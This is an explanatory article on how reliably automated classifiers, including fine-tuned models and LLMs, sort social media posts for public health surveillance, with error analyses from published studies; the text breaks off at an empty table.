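# Reliability of automated classification of health posts on social media for public health surveillance

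## How social media posts become a public health signal

Public health surveillance is the ongoing collection, analysis and interpretation of health data by agencies that intend to act on the results. According to Hall, Correa and colleagues in *Lexicon, Definitions, and Conceptual Framework for Public Health Surveillance*, the purpose of the data determines whether something is surveillance. Laboratory results, surveys, hospital records and internet data all qualify if an agency uses them to protect a population's health.

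Researchers began using social media for public health surveillance around 2009, when they started counting posts about influenza on Twitter (now X). A single project can collect millions of posts, far more than people can read, so researchers rely on a classifier, which is software that assigns each post to a category, such as "reports own illness" or "does not report own illness". They then treat the number of posts in a category as a sign of the population's health.

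### Why official figures lag, and what posts might add

A case of illness enters the official figures only after the person sees a doctor and gets a diagnosis, and the record passes from the clinic to a regional office and then to a national one. Susong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting*, measured this delay for dengue, a mosquito-borne viral infection. They saved successive copies of the case counts that countries in the Americas publish and compared each week's first figures with its final one. They found delays in 91.4% of the countries, and a week's count took 13.9 weeks on average to settle. Until then, the count is usually too low because some cases have not yet arrived, which makes an outbreak look smaller than it is.

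Dengue cases are reported slowly, but delays vary by disease, from several days for influenza to months for tuberculosis, according to *Nowcast-It*, an article on software that adjusts for them. In the United States, about 4,000 health care providers tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) each week how many visits they had for influenza-like illness (ILI), meaning a fever of at least 37.8 °C with a cough or sore throat. CDC revises these numbers as more data come in, according to its *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*. About 83% of the country's emergency departments also send CDC data, often within 24 hours, so social media posts can save little time in tracking influenza there.

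In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Infectious Disease Surveillance*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 262,278 self-reported cases among 7.3 million tweets about COVID-19 from January 2020 to April 2024. The curve of these cases ran an estimated 7.63 days ahead of the official one. However, they calculated this lead from past data, which can produce a best-case figure, according to *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance*. Any delay in receiving the new data also shortens the lead, so an indicator that runs two weeks ahead but takes a week to arrive gives one week's notice.

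Posts may be more useful for capturing cases that clinics miss than for speed. Many people with mild COVID-19 test themselves at home and never see a doctor, so clinics have no record of them, but some of them post about it. People also complain online about the side effects of their medicines and argue about vaccines. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (Salathé and Mohanty, 2025) reviews work on all of these. Much of that work depended on free data from Twitter, which the company withdrew in 2023. Full access reportedly costs about $42,000 a month. Mastodon and Bluesky remain open to researchers, but they have far fewer users, and those users have tended to lean left.

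### One post through the pipeline

Take an invented post from a Tuesday in January: "Day three of the flu. Fever won't shift and my throat is on fire."

First, a program requests every post on the platform that contains certain words. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, Signorini, Segre and Polgreen (2011), in *The Use of Twitter to Track Levels of Disease Activity*, used a list that included "flu", "swine", "tamiflu", "pneumonia" and "symptom". A sick person's post that reads "burning up, can't leave the sofa" matches none of these words, and later steps can't recover it. Narrower queries miss more posts. The vaccine monitoring system in *Monitoring User Opinions and Side Effects on COVID-19 Vaccines in the Twittersphere* required the words "covid" and "vaccine" plus a brand name, so it would have missed "that Pfizer jab wrecked my arm". The platform may also return only some of the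 matching posts.

Next the program removes reposts, copies and the output of bots, which are automated accounts posing as people. In *Twitter mining using semi-supervised classification for relevance filtering in syndromic surveillance*, Edo-Osagie, Smith and colleagues (2019) worked with Public Health England, then the national agency, on tweets about asthma and difficulty breathing. Cleaning reduced their 10.7 million tweets to 127,145. The flu post is kept if the bot detector classifies its author as human, but detectors sometimes mistake people for bots and bots for people. For *The Mutual Influence of the World Health Organization (WHO) and Twitter Users*, researchers discarded 67% of 656,805 accounts as bots, using a tool that correctly recognises about 93% of human accounts and so would wrongly discard about 7% of them.

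If the classifier works correctly, it then puts the post under "reports own illness". A false positive is a post that it wrongly puts in this category, and a false negative is a post that belongs in the category but that it misses.

The program then adds the post to a weekly total, usually for a particular place. If someone posts about the same flu on four days, one illness may be counted four times. If they write in January about the flu they had in November, the illness is counted in January. Location is even harder to determine because few people attach it to their posts. At most 0.3% of the tweets that Edo-Osagie and colleagues collected included coordinates. Researchers often use the location in users' profiles instead, which may be out of date or a joke.

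The raw number of posts reporting illness would rise whenever the platform gained users, so analysts divide it by the total number of posts to get an index. For example, 600 self-reports among 2 million posts in a week give an index of 3 per 10,000. If an election then doubles the number of other posts, the index falls by about half even though just as many people are ill.

Finally, an analyst decides whether the index shows anything meaningful, for example by comparing it with a baseline. CDC does this with clinic visits. Its baseline is the average share of visits for ILI during weeks with little influenza over the last three seasons, plus two standard deviations, which comes to 3.1% for the 2025–26 season. The analyst can still mistake a rise in worry for a rise in illness, or forget that the people who post are not the whole population.

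### Whose illness, and whose words

The flu post is a self-report, meaning the writer says they have or had the condition themselves. Another invented example is "Tested positive this morning, there goes my weekend."

A personal health mention reports a health problem of the post's author or of someone the author knows, as in "My dad's been in bed with flu since Sunday." The category therefore includes every self-report. *A Scalable Framework to Detect Personal Health Mentions on Twitter* (Yin, Fabbri and colleagues, 2015) requires the post to be about a specific person, which excludes praise for a charity that helps cancer patients.

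Reported speech means words in a post that belong to someone else, such as a quotation, a headline or a lyric. For example, the invented headline "'I thought I was dying': head teacher describes flu ordeal" has the "I" and the symptoms of a self-report, but the person who shared it may be well. In *Toward Using Twitter for Tracking COVID-19*, Klein, Magge and colleagues (2021) applied a filter for reported speech to some 160,000 tweets that looked like possible exposure to the virus, and removed about 30,000 of them.

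Projects differ in whose health they track. Xie and colleagues excluded a tweet about a friend's infection, while Klein and colleagues accepted tweets about members of the author's household. This choice matters more for some conditions than for others. In samples of 100 tweets per condition, Yin and colleagues found that 69 of the insomnia tweets were about the author and one was about someone else. Of the Down syndrome tweets, one was about the author and 21 were about someone else. Counting only self-reports would capture most of the personal information in the insomnia tweets but almost none in the Down syndrome tweets.

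### How the software sorts posts

Keyword rules are the oldest method. A developer writes patterns by hand, such as "I" or "my" followed within a few words by "flu" or "fever", and the software keeps the posts that match. These rules need few resources, and anyone can inspect them to see why a post was kept. They can also work well without a classifier. In *Using Social Media to Help Understand Patient-Reported Health Outcomes*, a study of long COVID, a rule based on personal pronouns performed better alone than combined with a general-purpose language classifier. Many projects use rules as a first filter. The patterns that Klein and colleagues wrote kept about 2% of more than 7 million tweets, and a second classifier then processed the tweets that were kept.

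That second classifier was fine-tuned. Developers start with a fairly small language model that has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text, then train it further on posts that people have labelled. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits the labels. The model can then give a probability for each category for a new post. Klein and colleagues had 8,976 labelled tweets and used 7,181 for training and 1,795 for testing. Labelling takes the most work, and people have to do more of it for each new task.

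A large language model (LLM) is a general text model that can classify posts from written instructions. The developer sends it each post with a plain-language description of the categories and perhaps a few examples. Salathé and Mohanty point out that one model can handle many languages, where researchers once often needed a separate classifier for each. In a pilot, they used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, to sort more than 90 million Mastodon posts by mood, topic and health content. They add that someone still needs to check the results against epidemiological data. An LLM removes the need to label thousands of posts for training, but people must still label some to measure how often it is wrong. Developers can also fine-tune an LLM, as Xie and colleagues did, so this method overlaps with the previous one.

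### Counting the errors

People test a classifier by labelling a set of posts by hand and comparing its output with these reference labels. The results fit in a two-by-two table. In an invented example, people label 10,000 posts and find 1,000 self-reports.

| | Self-report | Not a self-report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 800 (true positives) | 450 (false positives) | 1,250 |
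| Classifier does not flag it | 200 (false negatives) | 8,550 (true negatives) | 8,750 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Four measures follow from it:

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that truly belong to the category: 800 / 1,250 = 64%. Epidemiologists say positive predictive value.
- Recall is the share of true self-reports that the classifier flags: 800 / 1,000 = 80%. Epidemiologists say sensitivity.
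- Specificity is the share of the other posts that it correctly leaves alone: 8,550 / 9,000 = 95%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot earn a high score by doing well on only one.

Although the classifier has a specificity of 95%, more than a third of the posts it flags are not self-reports. Other posts outnumber self-reports nine to one, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them. These false positives outnumber the self-reports it misses, so the apparent share of self-reports is 12.5%, while the true share is 10%.

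Accuracy alone does not show any of this. The classifier in the table labels 93.5% of the posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 90% correctly and be useless. Edo-Osagie and colleagues warn against using accuracy for this reason. For comparison with a real system, the best classifier that Klein and colleagues tested had a precision and a recall of 0.76 each, and so an F1 score of 0.76. About a quarter of the tweets it flagged should not have been flagged, and it missed about a quarter of those it should have found. It was a version of the language model BERT trained on tweets about COVID-19. Standard BERT had an F1 score of 0.70.

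### What the output is for

Whether 0.76 is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with the posts.

An agency tracking whether flu is rising or falling can tolerate an apparent share of 12.5% when the true share is 10%, provided the classifier's error rates stay about the same every week. If those rates change partway through, for instance because users adopt new slang, they distort the trend. Salathé and Mohanty make a similar argument that the people who post need not represent the population, as long as their talk of symptoms rises and falls with real disease.

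Raising an alarm is more sensitive to errors. The agency sets a threshold for the index and investigates when the index crosses it, so errors are most harmful when they arrive in a burst. If a famous singer cancels a tour because of flu, fans may write many thousands of posts about it in a day, and misclassifying a small share of them can be enough to set off an alarm when no more people than usual are ill. Misses matter too, because an outbreak may begin with only a handful of posts. Edo-Osagie and colleagues had a weak signal and judged misses to be the worse error, so they preferred the F2 score, a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight. For the invented table, the F2 score is 0.76. A health department that has to send out staff at every alarm might reasonably choose a different measure.

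Surveillance sometimes depends on individual posts, such as a description of a bad reaction to a new drug. Xie and colleagues found lethargy and hallucinations among the symptoms in their tweets, neither of which was on the CDC's list for COVID-19. Steady error rates are not enough for this kind of work, because a single post can matter. If staff read every flagged post, they spend some time on the 450 false positives in the table but never see the 200 missed reports. If flagged posts go straight into a database, each false positive is recorded as a real case.

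## Which posts are misclassified, and why

A fine-tuned classifier learns from labelled posts which combinations of words tend to go with each category. If most self-reports in its training posts have "I" close to "tested positive", it will probably label a quotation with the same wording as a self-report, and miss a self-report worded differently. An LLM is trained on far more text and depends less on any single phrase. But it usually gets only the text of the post, without the conversation, the picture or the author's history, so it has to guess when the correct category depends on them.

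### One classifier's 41 errors

Klein, Kunatharaju and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Identifying Self-Reports of COVID-19 Diagnosis on Twitter*, looked for tweets whose authors reported their own COVID-19 diagnosis and gave some evidence of it, such as a positive test or a hospital stay. They collected about 600,000 tweets from July 2020 to May 2021 that mentioned COVID-19 together with a diagnosis, a hospital stay, or a test and the word "positive". They kept those that referred to the tweet's author, except those with certain references to people outside the author's household, which left 70,319 tweets. They labelled a random 10,000 of these by hand, and 1,728 were self-reports.

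They trained five classifiers on 8,000 of the labelled tweets and tested them on the other 2,000. The best was COVID-Twitter-BERT, which had an F1 score of 0.76 in the earlier exposure study by Klein and colleagues. This time it scored 0.94, with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.91, probably because people word reports of a diagnosis more uniformly than reports of a possible infection. It made 41 errors on the test tweets.

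| Error | What the tweet contained | Number |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Reported speech, such as a quotation | 4 |
| False positive | A positive antibody test | 2 |
| False positive | No cause given | 6 |
| False negative | A hospital stay | 11 |
| False negative | A mention of a negative test | 3 |
| False negative | Treatment for COVID-19 | 3 |
| False negative | No cause given | 12 |

The table is poor evidence of how common each type of error is, even for this classifier, though it is good evidence that these errors happen. Reported speech makes up a third of the false positives, but there are only twelve of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 61%. If the classifier had got two of the four quotations right, reported speech would have tied with antibody tests. Hospital stays make up 38% of the false negatives, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to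 56%.

The researchers later labelled 1,500 tweets that the classifier had flagged, some posted 15 months after the original collection, and 1,451 were real self-reports. The other 49 were false positives and would have been a firmer basis for a breakdown, but the article doesn't sort them by cause. Because this check covered only flagged tweets, it couldn't identify false negatives.

One of the tweets the classifier missed came from someone who had spent another night in hospital and was determined not to let Covid win. A human reader would infer that the person had been diagnosed with Covid, but the tweet mentions no test. Because the search had ensured that every tweet about a test contained "positive", the classifier probably learned to rely on that word. More labelled tweets from hospital patients might help, though the article doesn't report any attempt to add them.

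Relying on the word "positive" would also explain the antibody errors. One user was delighted to have tested positive for antibodies six months after a second vaccine dose, which is the result a vaccine should produce. To classify this post correctly, a classifier needs some knowledge of what an antibody test measures, which it can't get from the words "I tested positive" alone.

### Reported speech

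Another of Klein's false positives was a tweet quoting a college's public safety specialist, who recommended the vaccine and mentioned having tested positive in December. The quote is worded like a self-report, and only the quotation marks and the word "says" show that the "I" is not the person who posted it.

Routine cleaning can remove even those clues. Xie and colleagues deleted all punctuation, links and user names from their tweets, as well as stop words, which are common words that a developer considers uninformative. The invented headline about the head teacher's flu ordeal, for instance, would lose its quotation marks and the link to the newspaper. The words "head teacher describes" would remain, and a good model may still classify the post correctly from those, but it has less information than a human reader had.

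The simplest remedy is to discard every post with a link, as *Discovering Health Topics in Social Media Using Topic Models* did, since people who share news usually link to it. This also removes posts from patients who link to their own fundraising pages. Another option is to exclude retweets and quote tweets during collection, as *Using Social Media to Help Understand Patient-Reported Health Outcomes* did in its study of long COVID. Neither step removes posts in which someone types out a lyric or pastes a headline without its link.

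The reported-speech filter that Klein and colleagues applied in their exposure study removed about 30,000 of 160,000 matching tweets, or 19%. Golder, Klein and colleagues (2022) give the same figures for their British study, *A chronological and geographical analysis of personal reports of COVID-19 on Twitter*. Both projects started from the same tweets, so the figures are a single measurement.

Some of the 30,000 tweets that the filter removed may have been real reports of illness, because sick people often quote others, especially their doctors. Human labellers counted two such tweets that passed the filter as potential cases. In one, a traveller who had been ill since a trip to Seattle wanted a test, but the doctor's office had said to call the health department, and the health department had said to call the doctor. In the other, the user had a bad cold, and the doctor couldn't rule out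 coronavirus. A filter that looks for signs of quotation could easily discard a tweet like "Doctor took one look and said 'that's flu, go home'", even though it is a good self-report.

Neither article reports how many of the discarded tweets were real cases. Among the tweets that Klein and colleagues kept and labelled, 16% were potential cases, which would mean about 21,000 of the 130,000 that passed the filter. If 5% of the discarded tweets were also potential cases, the filter would have lost 1,500 potential cases, or about 7% of the total. The true percentage is unknown, but labelling a few hundred discarded tweets would have been enough to estimate it.

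The filter's developers built it for tweets about miscarriage, stillbirth and premature birth, and on those tweets it raised the accuracy of a simple word-based classifier from 78.0% to 80.8%. With a BERT classifier it raised precision but lowered recall, and the F1 score did not improve, possibly because BERT had already learned to recognise some of the quotations. The filter might still be useful with BERT if false alarms are a project's main concern, but probably not if the project is short of cases.

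### Illness in someone else

Sarker, Lakamana and colleagues (2023), in *#ChronicPain*, labelled 4,998 tweets that contained the phrase "chronic pain" or the matching hashtag, of which only 719 were self-reports. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.84. When they read its errors, they found that most of the false positives were about people close to the user. In one, written on Mother's Day, the user grieved for a mother who was still alive but whom chronic pain had taken away years ago. They give no counts, so we can't tell whether tweets about relatives caused more errors here than reported speech did in the COVID-19 tweets.

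These posts are hard to classify because they are personal. The Mother's Day tweet is emotional and mentions "my mom", and only its grammar shows that the pain is someone else's. A rule that looks for pronouns can't detect this. In the long COVID study, the filter that kept posts containing "I" or "me" had a precision of 0.75, so a quarter of the posts it kept were not self-reports. Adding a language classifier raised precision to 0.79 but lowered recall from 0.83 to 0.71.

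More elaborate search patterns have the same problem. Klein and Gonzalez-Hernandez (2020), in *An annotated data set for identifying women reporting adverse pregnancy outcomes*, searched the tweets of women who had announced a pregnancy, using patterns that required a reference to the user, a child or a birth before the mention of the pregnancy outcome. Of the 8,109 tweets they labelled, 55% did not report the user's own experience. Some were about a sister's baby or a friend's premature son. About 77% of the tweets matching the pattern for neonatal intensive care reported the user's own experience, compared with 39% for miscarriage and 16% for the main stillbirth pattern, which also picked up campaign hashtags.

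Tweets about birth defects described the poster's own experience even less often. In *Towards scaling Twitter for digital epidemiology of birth defects* (Klein, Sarker and colleagues, 2019), 90% of the 22,999 labelled tweets merely mentioned a defect.

Some developers write rules to exclude posts about other people's health. Ribeiro and Zutshi (2026), in *Self-Reported Health Outcomes in Metabolic Health YouTube Comments*, searched 43,111 comments under videos about low-carbohydrate diets for reports that the commenter's own health had improved. Their software looks for health words, then for signs of improvement, such as "lost 30 pounds", and then discards questions, hopes, general advice, negated outcomes and reports about other people. They checked 500 of the comments it flagged and confirmed 488.

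A few comments about relatives and acquaintances were still misclassified as positive, but the exact number is unclear because the article gives two conflicting breakdowns of its 11 false positives.

| Cause of the false positive | First breakdown | Second breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| The improvement was someone else's | 4 | 2 |
| An improvement within a story of decline | 4 | 4 |
| Advice or vague wording | 3 | 3 |
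| Total | 11 | 9 |

The article also mentions that the 11 errors came from nine separate comments, so the first breakdown may count errors and the second comments, although both give percentages out of 11. The article's table repeats the first breakdown. It is safest to say that other people's health accounted for two to four errors in 500 flagged comments, which is a very good result either way. The trade-off was that the software missed many real reports, with an estimated recall of 56%.

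LLMs seem to handle this distinction well, at least in plain cases. Ribeiro and Zutshi gave two OpenAI models the same coding instructions and 28 worked examples, then compared their answers with the human coder's on flagged comments. On whether a comment was first-person testimony, GPT-4.1 agreed with the coder on 468 of 471 comments and GPT-4o on 463 of 472. But about 98% of the comments were first-person testimony, so labeling every comment that way would have matched the coder about as often as GPT-4o did, though less often than GPT-4.1. Both models are now old, and a sample with many more comments about mothers and husbands would be a harder test.

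Smaller models can learn this distinction when the training labels are built around it. In *Using Longitudinal Twitter Data for Digital Epidemiology of Childhood Health Outcomes*, Klein, Gutiérrez Gómez and colleagues (2024) labelled 9,734 tweets to find those in which users reported having a child with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, autism, delayed speech or asthma. Their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.93. Tweets about a child's condition would be false positives in a project that counts only the user's own illness, so a classifier built for one project can perform badly in another.

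### Figurative and sarcastic wording

Health words often appear in posts that have nothing to do with health. *Discovering Health Topics in Social Media Using Topic Models* gives the examples "I'm sick of this" and a fan's claim to have Justin Bieber fever. The researchers searched for tweets containing any of 20,000 health phrases and paid people online to label a sample of the matches. Only 36.1% of the 5,128 usable tweets were about the poster's own health. The rest included news and advertisements as well as figures of speech, so the result shows how unreliable keyword matching is but not how often people use health words figuratively.

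A classifier that considers sequences of up to three words can avoid some misclassifications. "Sick" alone suggests illness, but the classifier can learn that "sick of this" is evidence against it. This works for phrases that appear often enough in the training posts, but not for newly invented jokes.

Identifying a word's part of speech can resolve some ambiguities. *Exploring the potential of online social listening for noncommunicable disease monitoring* used software to do this, so that "minor" as an adjective and "kid" as a verb would not count as references to children. This method can't distinguish "Bieber fever" from a real fever, because "fever" is a noun in both.

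Sarcasm can make a classifier miss a real illness or count a false one. To give two invented examples, "Third cold since September, living my best life" is a self-report in cheerful words, and "Oh no, I feel a terrible flu coming on, what a shame I'll miss the staff meeting" is an excuse. Ribeiro and Zutshi did not try to detect sarcasm. They argue that a sarcastic comment is unlikely to contain both a health word and a sign of improvement and still pass all their exclusions. Their small number of false positives is consistent with that argument. But people commenting on a diet video are mostly sincere, and the same rules might do worse on a platform where irony is the norm.

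Recent tests suggest that figurative language still causes LLMs some trouble. *FigSIM* (2026) is a collection of memes about suicide, labelled for metaphor, puns and irony. Of the models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at naming the figure of speech without worked examples, and Gemini 3 Pro was the best at judging how severe the suicidal content was. The models' errors included both adding wrong labels and missing correct ones. These results may not carry over to health surveillance, because a meme combines a picture with a caption, and naming a figure of speech is a different task from deciding whether someone is ill. A model could confuse irony with a pun and still understand that the author is joking. Newer models have also replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

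*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), a more general experiment, gives a reason for caution even when an LLM gets the answer right. It tested how well Qwen2.5-72B judges the relation between two sentences, for example whether the second follows from the first. The model received each pair twice, once with a metaphor and once with a literal paraphrase in its place. Depending on the dataset, it judged between 5% and 12% of all pairs correctly with the metaphor but incorrectly with the paraphrase, although one would expect the literal version to be easier. The model was evidently responding to the wording as well as the meaning. If it treats health posts the same way, it may classify "Bieber fever" correctly because the phrase is familiar, but misclassify a phrase that is new to it.

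### Illness that the author only implies

Classifiers can miss posts by people who don't say they have a health condition, and people often leave this out. For example, the classifier of Sarker and colleagues missed a tweet that describes mindfully dancing to favourite songs as music therapy for chronic pain. The writer reports feeling wonderful afterwards but never mentions being in pain. A reader has to infer that someone who recommends a therapy from personal experience probably needs it.

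Euphemisms are a related problem. In the pregnancy tweets of Klein and Gonzalez-Hernandez, some women reported a loss only by calling a later child a "rainbow baby", meaning a baby born after a miscarriage, a stillbirth or an infant's death. Others wrote that a baby was "born sleeping". The researchers found such expressions by reading the tweets that their first patterns had matched, adding new phrases to the search and reading again. They also generated common misspellings automatically. The process is slow, but the search can then find posts it would otherwise miss.

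Posts about vague symptoms are harder to classify because no list of phrases can establish what the author has. Golder and colleagues separated "probable" cases, such as people with a fever and a cough, from "possible" ones, such as people with less typical symptoms or recent travel. They counted people who simply felt unwell as neither. Their classifier had an F1 score of 0.64 for probable cases and 0.53 for possible ones. The score rose to 0.68 when they merged the two groups, so part of the difficulty was telling the groups apart. People also disagree about how to label such posts, which limits what any classifier can learn from them.

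It is difficult to tell how much implicit wording mattered in the YouTube comments, because the study gives two conflicting explanations for the comments it missed. Ribeiro and Zutshi read 510 comments that their software had not flagged and found 27 that it should have. In the text, they say that 23 of the 27 used sentence structures the rules did not cover and that the list of health words was adequate, so they argue for better sentence patterns. In their table, they attribute ten misses to colloquial descriptions of symptoms, eight to implicit emotional language, seven to borderline cases and only two to missing patterns. For the colloquial group, they recommend a larger vocabulary. They also report an F1 score of 28.3%, although their precision and recall give about 71%. Reading a sample of missed comments would be a better guide to improving a similar tool than either explanation.

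Adding labelled posts improves classification slowly. Sarker and colleagues trained their classifier on increasingly large portions of their data and extrapolated from the results. They estimated that raising the F1 score from 0.84 to 0.87 would require about three times as many labelled tweets.

When a post's wording is indirect, an LLM's most typical mistake may be to label it neutral. *Large Language Models' Varying Accuracy in Recognizing Risk-Promoting and Health-Supporting Sentiments* (2025) compared GPT and Llama models with human readers on messages about human papillomavirus vaccination and heated tobacco. In one set of tobacco messages, GPT agreed with people on 72.6% of those they had labelled risk-promoting. It called 22.0% neutral and only 3.0% health-supporting, the opposite label. Llama called 11.5% neutral and 5.5% health-supporting. The study tested how well models recognize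 attitudes, not illness, but a surveillance team that offers an LLM a "neutral" or "unclear" category should still check which posts end up in it.

### Negation, past illness and mixed messages

Klein's classifier missed 29 tweets, three of which mentioned a negative test. In one of these, a woman wrote that she had tested positive but her boyfriend, who shared a bed with her every night, had tested negative. The classifier had to match each result to the right person.

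Some systems remove negation from posts before classifying them. *Exploring the potential of online social listening for noncommunicable disease monitoring* cleaned its tweets with a standard list of stop words from NLTK, a popular programming toolkit. That list includes "not" and "no", as well as "I", "my" and "she", so "I do not have flu" and "she has flu" both become "flu". This may be harmless when the aim is only to find out which topics people discuss, but it removes the words needed to identify self-reports. Modern language models don't need this step, so developers who reuse an old cleaning script should check whether it still includes it.

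Rules that exclude negated statements can misclassify posts because "no" can signal either a good outcome or a bad one. Ribeiro and Zutshi discard negated outcomes but count "no longer need medication" as an improvement, and someone has to write each such exception by hand.

A classifier may also respond to the name of a disorder when the writer of a post denies having it. Miranda e Silva, Rodrigues and Vital Brazil (2026), in *On the interface between linguistics, computer science and psychiatry*, trained BERT to predict from Reddit posts whether the writer had schizophrenia. They marked which of 18 medical forum posts contained words such as "schizophrenic" or the name of an antipsychotic drug. The model was more likely to correctly attribute a post to someone with schizophrenia if it contained such a word. The researchers also marked these words in denials, where they could mislead the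 model. But 18 posts were only enough to suggest that the model relied on vocabulary, and the researchers did not test denials separately.

Posts about events that never happened can look like reports of real ones. In the data of Klein and Gonzalez-Hernandez, one woman tweeted that she had dreamed her baby arrived two months early, and another that she had bad cramps and was praying her baby would not come early. Both tweets mention the outcome and the author's own child, so a classifier has to account for the word "dream" or "praying" to avoid counting a premature birth.

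Posts about past illness are hard to classify partly because whether they should count depends on what the system measures. Klein's classifier missed a tweet from someone who had recovered from COVID-19 after antibody treatment, had since been vaccinated, and wanted to know whether a 90% chance of avoiding reinfection was accurate. The tweet was a true self-report because the project accepted past diagnoses, but a system that estimates this week's infections would have to exclude it. Xie and colleagues included dates and periods of infection among their labelling criteria, which is a sensible start. A separate category for past illness would also help when people give enough information to use it, but many don't.

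Software that judges one phrase at a time misclassifies comments with mixed messages. An invented example is "Lost 20 pounds in the first month, then my gallbladder gave out and I've never felt worse", which reports a clear improvement but is a warning overall. Both breakdowns of the YouTube errors attribute four false positives to this pattern. Ribeiro and Zutshi suggest software that analyses the whole comment, but they did not build it. They also used two LLMs to sort a sample of comments by sentiment. The models agreed on both health relevance and tone for 495 health comments, and they labelled 88 of these (about 18%) as mixed. Such comments are therefore common enough to matter, at least on these channels.

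Some users report a symptom and then explain it away, as in "coughing my lungs out, should never have tried that cigar". Golder and colleagues told their labellers not to count a symptom if the user blamed smoking, asthma or something similar, so the classifier has to learn that a symptom reported in the first half of a sentence may not count because of the second half.

### Posts too short to carry context

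A post that reads only "Still positive" may refer to a COVID-19 test, a pregnancy test or the person's outlook on life. The person's friends know which it is because they read yesterday's post. Even a better classifier could not determine the meaning from those two words alone.

In the study of Reddit posts, Miranda e Silva and colleagues found that the model misclassified short posts more often than long ones, even after they had removed posts with fewer than five words. The model was doing a different task, though, because it had to identify which posts came from people with self-reported schizophrenia. The researchers used 31,278 posts on any topic, half from 183 people who said they had schizophrenia and half from other users. The model was right about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

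The effect was small, however. Whether a result was a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in post length. The largest gap was among people with schizophrenia, where the posts the model recognised were about 19 words longer on average than those it missed. Among other users, correctly and incorrectly classified posts did not differ significantly in length. Short posts seem to have made the model more likely to miss people with schizophrenia, but not much more likely to flag other users by mistake.

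This may be partly because people with schizophrenia wrote longer posts in this sample, averaging 39 words against 31, which could have led the model to associate length with the diagnosis. If so, it should also have wrongly flagged longer posts by other users, but there is no clear sign that it did. The model also did worse in forums built around pictures, where a reply often makes sense only next to the image, and better in some forums where people ask for advice. But it did badly in a casual conversation forum whose posts averaged about 42 words, so length is only a rough guide to how much useful context a post contains.

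The YouTube comments seem to show the opposite pattern. Among comments the software had not flagged, Ribeiro and Zutshi found missed reports in 1.7% of those under 50 words, 10% of those between 50 and 150 words, and 11.7% of the longest. They suggest that people who write at length describe their health in more complicated ways, which hand-written patterns fail to match. That may be true, but these are shares of all unflagged comments, including those with no health report. Long comments under a diet video are more likely to contain a report that could be missed, so the figures don't establish that long reports are harder to detect.

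Careless cleaning also does more harm to short posts, because each word carries more of the meaning. Sarker and colleagues describe a tweet the classifier missed, whose author was trying to focus on other things so that the brain would turn down the pain. In the version they print, placeholders replace both numbers in the pain score. They attribute the error to incomplete information and add that a human reviewer would still have had enough context. If the classifier received the same version, it could not have distinguished a pain score of two from a score of nine.

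A common remedy is to set a minimum post length, as Miranda e Silva and colleagues recommend. This suits their purpose because they study sentence structure, which is hard to analyse in very short posts. It suits surveillance less well because it can exclude clear self-reports, such as the three-word post "Tested positive. Ugh." It would make more sense to give the classifier the post being replied to, or a few of the author's earlier posts. Sarker and colleagues collected about 150 earlier posts for each person their classifier had identified, but they used them to study treatments and did not test whether the extra context would have corrected the classifier's mistakes.

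## Defining a case and labelling posts

Developers train a classifier on one set of reference labels and test it on another, so a vague labelling rule weakens both steps. Epidemiologists address the same problem by writing a case definition, a set of criteria for deciding who has the condition, before they count patients. According to CDC's *Outbreak and Case Definitions*, it covers person, place, time and clinical features. For posts, the place usually comes from location data. Labellers must decide whose illness counts, how recent it has to be and how much evidence is enough, and they need an instruction for posts that leave any of these unclear.

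### Strict and loose rules

A case definition that suits one purpose can be wrong for another. CDC's *Lesson 1: Introduction to Epidemiology* gives the example of a suspected case of rubella, defined as "any generalized rash illness of acute onset". This definition also covers measles, chickenpox and drug allergies, but health officials accept that when they must not miss a case. Investigators looking for the source of a Salmonella outbreak do better to include only people with a laboratory-confirmed infection, because anyone whose diarrhoea has another cause will confuse the search.

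WHO's *Global Influenza Programme* defines influenza-like illness (ILI) as a measured fever of at least 38 °C and a cough, starting within the last ten days. WHO notes that the definition should describe trends and need not capture every case. CDC sets a slightly lower fever threshold and accepts a sore throat in place of a cough, so the two organisations would count somewhat different patients.

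Researchers who label posts differ much more in what they count as a case. Xie and colleagues, who counted only tweets about the author's own COVID-19, gave their labellers 13 criteria. A tweet should use the first person, describe symptoms, give the time of the infection, mention a test result and contain "substantial evidence" such as medical records. Hardly any tweet could meet all of these criteria, and the list doesn't specify how many are enough. One labeller could therefore insist on a test result while another accepted a cough and a fever.

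Klein and colleagues wanted to find infections that testing had missed, so they used a loose rule that accepted possible exposure as well as illness in the user's household. One tweet qualified because a girl in the user's class had the virus. *Extending A Chronological and Geographical Analysis of Personal Reports of COVID-19 on Twitter to England, UK* counted people as "probable" cases if they had been refused a test.

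In *Comparison of pretrained transformer-based models for influenza and COVID-19 detection*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set the loosest rule on whose illness counts. They labelled tweets from Saskatchewan and included people the user had only encountered in public, so a complaint about a stranger coughing on the bus could count as a plausible case. They excluded side effects of COVID-19 vaccines, which was sensible because a post about fever and aches after an injection reads much like one about an infection.

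### A short guide and six posts

Suppose an agency wants to know whether flu-like illness is rising this week. A short guide for its labellers might be:

1. **Whose illness:** count only the author's own.
2. **How recent:** the author is ill now or fell ill in the last ten days. Treat the present tense as "now".
3. **What evidence:** a positive test, a diagnosis, the author's own statement that they have flu, or a fever together with a cough or sore throat.
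4. **Doubtful posts:** if the answer depends on something outside the post, choose "unclear" and note what is missing.

The table applies this guide to six invented posts, all dated 30 January. The last column gives each post's likely category in a scheme from the SMM4H shared tasks, which are research competitions in classifying health posts.

| Post | This guide | SMM4H scheme |
|---|---|---|
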